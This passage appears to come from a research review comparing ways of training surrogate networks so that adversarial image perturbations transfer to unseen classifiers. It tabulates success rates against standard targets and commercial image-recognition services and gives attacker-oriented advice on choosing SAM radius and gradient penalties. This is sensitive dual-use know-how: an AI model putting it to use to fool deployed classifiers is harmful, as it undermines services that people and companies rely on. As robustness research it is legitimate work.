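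The cosine at the clean image also doesn't measure alignment after the attack's first step. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measures local gradient consistency, which is how stable the surrogate's gradient stays when the image changes by about as much as random resizing would change it. This is closer to the scale of a real attack than a Hessian at one point, and an attacker can compute it without the target. However, it doesn't show whether the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) similarly argues in its theoretical analysis that flatness cannot guarantee high transfer unless the surrogates' weaknesses also resemble the target's.

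Zhang and colleagues suggest that attackers estimate gradient alignment by comparing their own models, with one standing in for the target. They measured cosines between the gradients of ResNet18 networks trained in different ways and argued that their conclusions extend to other architectures because angles obey the triangle inequality. But the inequality is too weak to support this. Suppose the stand-in's gradient is 82 degrees from the target's, which is the average angle for the standard surrogate. The inequality then guarantees a positive cosine between surrogate and target only if the surrogate is within 8 degrees of the stand-in, a cosine of 0.99. The unconstrained MNIST pairs were 78 degrees apart even though they shared an architecture.

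Comparing ResNet18 networks with one another partly predicted which methods would improve alignment with VGG16 targets. Among the ResNet18 networks, SAM was the only method that improved alignment for every kind of training, and it also did so with the VGG16 targets. But the Jacobian penalty improved alignment with all six VGG16 targets too, which the ResNet18 comparison had not predicted. An attacker who wants to estimate alignment should therefore include stand-ins for the target from several architectures.

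## Transfer success at comparable clean accuracy

Gradient alignment only partly predicts how well a surrogate transfers, so an attacker also has to compare success rates between surrogates of similar clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested every method discussed here except weight decay on the same targets, and the head-to-head comparison of the penalties with the other methods rests on their study alone. The table sets clean accuracy beside the untargeted success rate at 8/255, averaged over the four standard targets for each dataset:

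| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 success | ImageNette accuracy | ImageNette success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.40% | 81.1% | 96.74% | 27.1% |
| Slight adversarial training | 94.30% | 86.9% | 95.99% | 58.1% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 92.76% | 95.0% | 96.13% | 67.9% |
| Jacobian penalty | 94.46% | 94.1% | 96.28% | 69.8% |
| SAM | 95.20% | 97.1% | 97.53% | 52.1% |

All four methods beat standard training on both datasets. SAM did best on CIFAR-10 but worst of the four on ImageNette, where the two penalties led. The gains are larger on ImageNette partly because attacks from the standard CIFAR-10 surrogate already succeeded 81.1% of the time, which left at most 18.9 points to gain.

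The result for slight adversarial training depends on the training budget. The ImageNette surrogate was almost certainly trained with a budget of 1 in Euclidean length, which Zhang and colleagues give for the slightly robust surrogate in their tests on commercial classifiers. The CIFAR-10 surrogate lost only 0.1 points of accuracy, which suggests it was trained with one of the smaller budgets they tried. Attacks might transfer better from a surrogate trained with a different budget.

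### Surrogates of nearly equal accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the surrogates with standard training, slight adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty differ in clean accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points, but their transfer attacks succeed 81.1%, 86.9% and 94.1% of the time, respectively. The Jacobian penalty did not lower accuracy, so a change in accuracy cannot explain its advantage.

The accuracies come from a single random seed, while the success rates are averages over three. In Gubri and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of standard CIFAR-10 networks varied by about ±0.4 points between runs, so a gap of 0.16 points is negligible and even half a point could be chance.

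The input-gradient penalty is harder to judge because its CIFAR-10 surrogate was 1.6 points less accurate than the standard one. The surrogate closest to it in accuracy used explicit gradient regularization, which penalizes the gradient with respect to the weights. That surrogate had 92.83% accuracy and a 90.5% success rate, 4.5 points lower than the input-gradient penalty's success rate.

This still leaves open how well a standard surrogate with 92.8% accuracy would have transferred. It might have done well, since Gubri and colleagues found that transfer fell towards the end of standard training on CIFAR-10, even as accuracy rose. Part of the penalty's gain could therefore come from preventing the network from reaching the state it would be in at the end of standard training. Checking this would require stopping standard training at about 92.8% accuracy and attacking that network in the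 same way.

SAM's surrogate was 0.8 points more accurate than the standard one, but higher accuracy alone does not seem to improve transfer. Attacks from the mildest Cutout surrogate, which was 95.09% accurate, succeeded 80.3% of the time, slightly less often than attacks from the standard surrogate. Attacks from the mildest Mixup surrogate, which was 95.04% accurate, succeeded only 59.9% of the time. Data augmentation also changes what a network learns, so these surrogates are imperfect controls for SAM.

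On ImageNette, surrogates trained with slight adversarial training, an input-gradient penalty or a Jacobian penalty had clean accuracies within 0.3 points of one another. Attacks built on the input-gradient surrogate had a transfer success rate about 10 points higher than those built on the slightly adversarially trained one, and attacks built on the Jacobian surrogate about 12 points higher. The Jacobian penalty's lead over slight adversarial training is clear against VGG16 and DenseNet121, at 16 and 18 points. Against the other two targets, the lead is 8 and 4 points, and the error bars overlap.

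The ImageNette data don't show which of the two penalties gives better transfer. The input-gradient penalty's results varied greatly between seeds, with a spread of ±16.4 points against MobileNetV2 and about ±14 against VGG16 and Xception. The Jacobian penalty's largest spread was ±5.6. Even if two methods have the same average success, the one that sometimes produces a much worse surrogate is riskier for an attacker who trains only one.

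### The order changes with the perturbation budget

These are the average untargeted success rates at a smaller and a larger budget:

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | ImageNette, 4/255 | ImageNette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 55.2% | 93.8% | 11.3% | 59.1% |
| Slight adversarial training | 57.0% | 96.8% | 16.6% | 97.1% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 59.5% | 99.8% | 22.7% | 96.1% |
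| Jacobian penalty | 74.2% | 98.7% | 26.5% | 94.8% |
| SAM | 75.9% | 99.9% | 19.5% | 86.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the Jacobian penalty and SAM raised transfer success by about 20 points over standard training, while the input-gradient penalty and slight adversarial training raised it by fewer than five. Against DenseNet121, the target that the standard surrogate fooled most often, the input-gradient penalty reached 63.7% and slight adversarial training 65.3%, both below the 70.7% for standard training.

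This split matches the gradient alignment measurements, where only the Jacobian penalty and SAM, of the four methods, improved alignment. Alignment matters most at small budgets. At 8/255 the input-gradient penalty overtook the Jacobian penalty, but only by a point and with a less accurate surrogate. At 16/255 nearly every attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded, so the remaining differences mean little.

At matched accuracy on CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty's advantage over slight adversarial training shrank as the perturbation budget grew, from 17 points at 4/255 to 7 at 8/255 and 2 at 16/255.

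The order changed more on ImageNette. Slight adversarial training was three points behind SAM at 4/255, six points ahead at 8/255 and eleven points ahead at 16/255. It had the highest average of any single method at 16/255, but its one-point lead over the input-gradient penalty is too small to trust. Testing only at 16/255 would still have made slight adversarial training look like the best choice, even though it was the weakest of the four at 4/255.

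### Targeted attacks

Targeted success is lower, so fewer of the CIFAR-10 results are close to 100%:

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | ImageNette, 8/255 | ImageNette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21.6% | 46.1% | 63.7% | 10.0% | 33.3% |
| Slight adversarial training | 24.5% | 60.3% | 78.2% | 28.3% | 89.1% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 24.4% | 68.5% | 88.9% | 41.2% | 88.6% |
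| Jacobian penalty | 40.5% | 77.7% | 90.6% | 45.8% | 84.0% |
| SAM | 38.5% | 77.7% | 94.0% | 24.7% | 68.6% |

For the three CIFAR-10 surrogates with matched accuracy, the gaps at 8/255 were much wider than in the untargeted test. The Jacobian penalty beat standard training by 32 points, slight adversarial training by 17, and the input-gradient penalty, which had been slightly ahead in the untargeted test at this budget, by 9.

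One possible reason is that the input-gradient penalty acts only on the gradient for the true class, while the Jacobian penalty also limits the gradient that a targeted attack follows. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and the Jacobian penalty's better alignment could also explain the difference.

On ImageNette, the methods rank in the same order under targeted and untargeted attacks at both budgets in the table. At 4/255, no single method averaged more than 7.5% success, so the attack was too weak for us to learn much about the surrogates.

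### SAM with a larger radius

SAM's low ranking on ImageNette may partly reflect its radius $\rho$, the distance it moves the weights before computing the gradient. For their main ImageNette comparison, Zhang and colleagues used 0.2, the smallest of the five values they tried on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, they tried no value above 0.2.

Gubri and colleagues chose their unusually large radius by tuning for transfer on CIFAR-10. They tuned on different images and target models from those in the final test, so that the choice would not favour the final targets. The best value was 0.3 or 0.4 (their text and their list of settings differ), whereas the original SAM paper used 0.05 for clean accuracy. Gubri and colleagues then used the larger radius on ImageNet too.

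The table gives untargeted success at 4/255 with ResNet-50 surrogates, averaged over ten targets. The cost is the number of forward and backward passes relative to standard training:

| Surrogate | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet success | ImageNet cost | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.7% | 17.8% | 1 | 94.5% | 56.1% | 1 |
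| Standard training, stopped early | – | 20.0% | 0.77 | – | 70.2% | 0.36 |
| Slight adversarial training | – | 49.7% | 4 | – | 62.5% | 8 |
| SAM, large radius | 74.5% | 48.8% | 2 | 94.6% | 85.5% | 2 |

Large-radius SAM's transfer success rate was higher than early stopping's by 28.8 points on ImageNet and 15.3 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the surrogates with standard training and large-radius SAM had almost the same accuracy, but SAM's success rate was 29 points higher.

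SAM's usual radius of 0.05 gave a more accurate CIFAR-10 network, at 95.3%, but its transfer success rate was only 77.3%. The larger radius lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and raised transfer success by about eight points. An attacker who tunes SAM for clean accuracy will therefore pick a radius that is too small for transfer.

Variants of SAM can improve on these results or require less computation. An adaptive version, which scales the move to the size of the weights, reached 53.1% on ImageNet and 85.7% on CIFAR-10 with the same amount of computation as SAM. LookSAM, which computes the extra gradient only once every five steps after the first three epochs, required 1.2 times as much computation as standard training and reached 34.9% on ImageNet and 77.5% on CIFAR-10.

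A large-radius surrogate also works with better methods of crafting adversarial examples. Gubri and colleagues combined it with nine such methods on ImageNet, and average success rose in every case, by 0.4 to 35.5 points. For example, average success rose from 47.0% to 72.5% with random resizing during a 4/255 attack. The smallest gains came with a method that already collects several surrogates by continuing training at a high learning rate.

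### Large-radius SAM against slight adversarial training

Gubri and colleagues do not give the clean accuracy of their slightly robust surrogates, so their comparison of SAM with slight adversarial training is not matched on accuracy. For ImageNet, they used the network that Springer and colleagues had attacked, which was trained with a budget of 0.1. For CIFAR-10, they trained their own with a budget of 0.025.

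On ImageNet, SAM had an average transfer success rate of 25.2% across the ten targets at 2/255, compared with 17.9% for slight adversarial training. The two methods were almost equal at 4/255, and at 8/255 slight adversarial training was ahead, with 76.6% to SAM's 69.0%. Zhang and colleagues saw the same reversal on ImageNette, with a tenfold larger training budget and a different range of attack budgets, so it is less likely to be an accident of one study's settings.

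The type of target mattered as much as the budget. At 8/255, SAM was slightly ahead against the four ResNet-type targets and VGG19, while slight adversarial training won against the other five. Its largest leads were against targets unlike the ResNet-50 surrogate:

| ImageNet target, 8/255 | SAM, large radius | Slight adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 95.4% |
| VGG19 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
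| Inception v3 | 42.3% | 66.3% |
| Swin-S (a transformer) | 19.0% | 39.1% |
| ViT-B (a transformer) | 9.1% | 38.5% |

Springer and colleagues had also found slightly robust surrogates especially useful against transformers. Zhang and colleagues used only convolutional networks as standard targets in their main comparison, so their ranking may understate the benefit of slight adversarial training. They also did not test how well attacks from surrogates with the input-gradient or Jacobian penalty transfer to transformers.

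On CIFAR-10, SAM had the highest transfer success at every budget. At 2/255, slight adversarial training did worse than standard training, averaging 19.8% against 26.8% over nine targets. This resembles its poor result against DenseNet121 in the other study and supports the view that slight adversarial training helps only when the attack budget is reasonably large.

SAM can also improve transformers as surrogates. Zhang and colleagues compared published ImageNet models that differ in training and in the size of the patches they divide images into. A transformer with 16-pixel patches trained with SAM had 80.2% accuracy, and an ordinary one with 32-pixel patches had 80.7%. At 16/255, the average success rate against six convolutional targets was 60.6% with the SAM model as surrogate and 39.3% with the ordinary one.

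Comparing these two transformers does not isolate the effect of SAM. The ordinary transformer had extra pretraining and was fine-tuned with Mixup and other augmentation, while the SAM transformer was trained from scratch without them. Since Mixup made surrogates worse in the same study, leaving it out could account for part of the gain.

### SAM combined with a penalty

Zhang and colleagues combined SAM with each input-space penalty because SAM improved alignment while the penalties lowered curvature more. The table gives clean accuracy and untargeted success at 4/255 and 8/255:

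| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | ImageNette accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 95.20% | 75.9% | 97.1% | 97.53% | 19.5% | 52.1% |
| SAM with input-gradient penalty | 92.72% | 61.7% | 96.7% | 96.51% | 28.6% | 78.1% |
| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 95.16% | 81.0% | 98.4% | 96.79% | 33.0% | 77.3% |

The combination with the Jacobian penalty is the most striking example of higher transfer success at similar clean accuracy. On ImageNette, its accuracy was within 0.05 points of the standard surrogate's, and its success rate was 77.3%, compared with 27.1% for the standard surrogate. On both datasets, it also had higher accuracy and a higher success rate than the surrogate with the Jacobian penalty alone.

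Adding the input-gradient penalty to SAM did not always help. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, it lowered SAM's success rate by 14 points and its clean accuracy by 2.5 points. It also lowered SAM's gradient alignment, which could explain the drop in success. But on ImageNette at 16/255, this combination had the highest average success rate, 98.6%, compared with 96.8% for SAM with the Jacobian penalty.

In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SAM with the Jacobian penalty reached 87.0% transfer success, while SAM alone and the Jacobian penalty alone each reached 77.7%. On ImageNette, the two combinations both reached about 52%, and the best single method reached 45.8%.

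SAM and a gradient penalty each roughly double the computation in a training step, so combining them takes about four times as much as standard training if the penalty is included in both of SAM's gradient computations. This is still less than ten-step adversarial training requires.

Further standard training can undo part of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues continued training their CIFAR-10 surrogates at a high learning rate, saved several versions and attacked them together. For a surrogate first trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty, continuing with ordinary training lowered average success at 4/255 from 80.5% to 74.1%, even though the attack now used several models. Continuing with SAM and the penalty raised it to 83.2%.

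### A second attack

To check whether their results depended on PGD, Zhang and colleagues repeated the untargeted tests with AutoAttack, a sequence of attacks that includes one without gradients. These are the average success rates at 8/255:

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 65.7% | 25.8% |
| Slight adversarial training | 79.5% | 57.2% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84.9% | 65.9% |
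| Jacobian penalty | 80.2% | 70.0% |
| SAM | 88.7% | 50.6% |
| SAM with input-gradient penalty | 87.1% | 74.5% |
| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 90.4% | 76.3% |

With AutoAttack, the four single methods and standard training rank in the same order as with PGD on both datasets. But on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the Jacobian penalty's lead over slight adversarial training shrinks from seven points with PGD to less than one with AutoAttack. It leads by 11 points at 4/255 and trails by two at 16/255. Its lead over standard training at equal accuracy is larger, at 14.5 points for 8/255.

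AutoAttack also seems to reward surrogates for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the success rates of the best surrogates levelled off just below their clean accuracies:

| Surrogate | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack success, 16/255 | PGD success, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | 92.76% | 92.1% | 99.8% |
| SAM with input-gradient penalty | 92.72% | 92.6% | 100.0% |
| SAM | 95.20% | 94.3% | 99.9% |
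| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 95.16% | 94.7% | 99.9% |

A likely explanation is that AutoAttack leaves an image unchanged if the surrogate already misclassifies it, and an unchanged image has little chance of fooling the target. PGD perturbs every image, so its success rate is not limited in this way. At large budgets, AutoAttack's two-point gap between SAM and the input-gradient penalty is therefore probably due to a difference in clean accuracy, not in how well the perturbations transfer.

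### Commercial services

Zhang and colleagues also tested their ImageNette examples on image classifiers from Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They cite a large earlier study of such services by Mao and colleagues, which found no strong correlation between transfer success and adversarial training or data augmentation of the surrogate. The untargeted success rates at 8/255 were:

| Surrogate | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
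|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 9.4% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| Slight adversarial training, budget 1 | 9.6% | 38.2% | 35.0% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 10.4% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| Jacobian penalty | 9.8% | 46.4% | 48.2% |
| SAM | 10.2% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| SAM with input-gradient penalty | 11.0% | 54.2% | 55.8% |
| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 11.4% | 45.8% | 48.0% |

On Baidu and Alibaba, the penalties again beat SAM and slight adversarial training, and all four beat standard training. Adding SAM to the Jacobian penalty made no difference here, although it had helped against the standard ImageNette targets. SAM with the input-gradient penalty did best on both services. At 16/255 it reached 93.4% on Alibaba, compared with 52.2% for standard training.

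The Amazon results at 8/255 are too close to rank the surrogates. Every rate in the test is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests 500 images per setting, so a difference of two points would be ten images. The differences are clearer at 16/255, where the rate is 13.4% for standard training, about 23% for each penalty and 28.4% for SAM with the input-gradient penalty.

The services' success rates are also hard to compare with those on ordinary classifiers. For the standard surrogate at 8/255, the targeted success rate on Amazon was 23.0%, higher than the untargeted rate of 9.4%. This would be impossible if the service returned one label per image, because every successful targeted attack would also be a successful untargeted one. The service probably returns several labels, and the two tests must count them differently. Surrogates can still be usefully compared within one column.

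### A sweep matched on accuracy

All these comparisons use one strength of each method. The main tables do not show how transfer success changes with penalty strength, or how much accuracy an attacker would lose for each further gain. On CIFAR-10, a weaker input-gradient penalty might keep most of its advantage at 94% accuracy, or might lose it. The Jacobian penalty might also do better at a strength between those tried, and SAM might do better at a larger radius.

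A better experiment would train surrogates at about eight strengths of each method, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with at least five seeds at each strength. It would include weight decay and extend SAM's radius to at least the 0.4 in Gubri and colleagues' settings. Recording clean accuracy and transfer success for every network would give a curve for each method, and one could compare the curves at the same accuracy, such as 93%, 94% and 95% on CIFAR-10.

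Standard networks saved at several points during training would provide another curve, showing how much transfer an attacker can gain just by using a less accurate surrogate. If the input-gradient penalty's curve stayed above this one at 92.8% clean accuracy, the loss of accuracy could not explain the penalty's gain in transfer.

The targets should include transformers as well as convolutional networks, and the attacks should cover several budgets, since the target architecture and the budget can each reverse the ranking of the methods. The experimenter should tune each method's strength on targets separate from the final ones, as Gubri and colleagues did. Otherwise, a method with more settings to try has more chances to fit the final targets by luck.

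Much of the software already exists in Zhang and colleagues' code. Its catalogue page on Ecosyste.ms, *TransferAttackSurrogates*, lists commands for running SAM, adversarial training, the input-gradient penalty, the Jacobian penalty, and SAM with the input-gradient penalty, all from one training script.

With eight strengths and five seeds, each method needs 40 networks. Measured in matrix products, the CIFAR-10 sweep would take as much computation as about 590 standard training runs, and ten-step adversarial training would account for more than half of it. Using one attack step instead of ten would reduce the total to about 350 runs. On ImageNette, five seeds would probably be too few for the input-gradient penalty. If its spread of 14 points is a standard deviation, an average over five networks would be uncertain by about six points.
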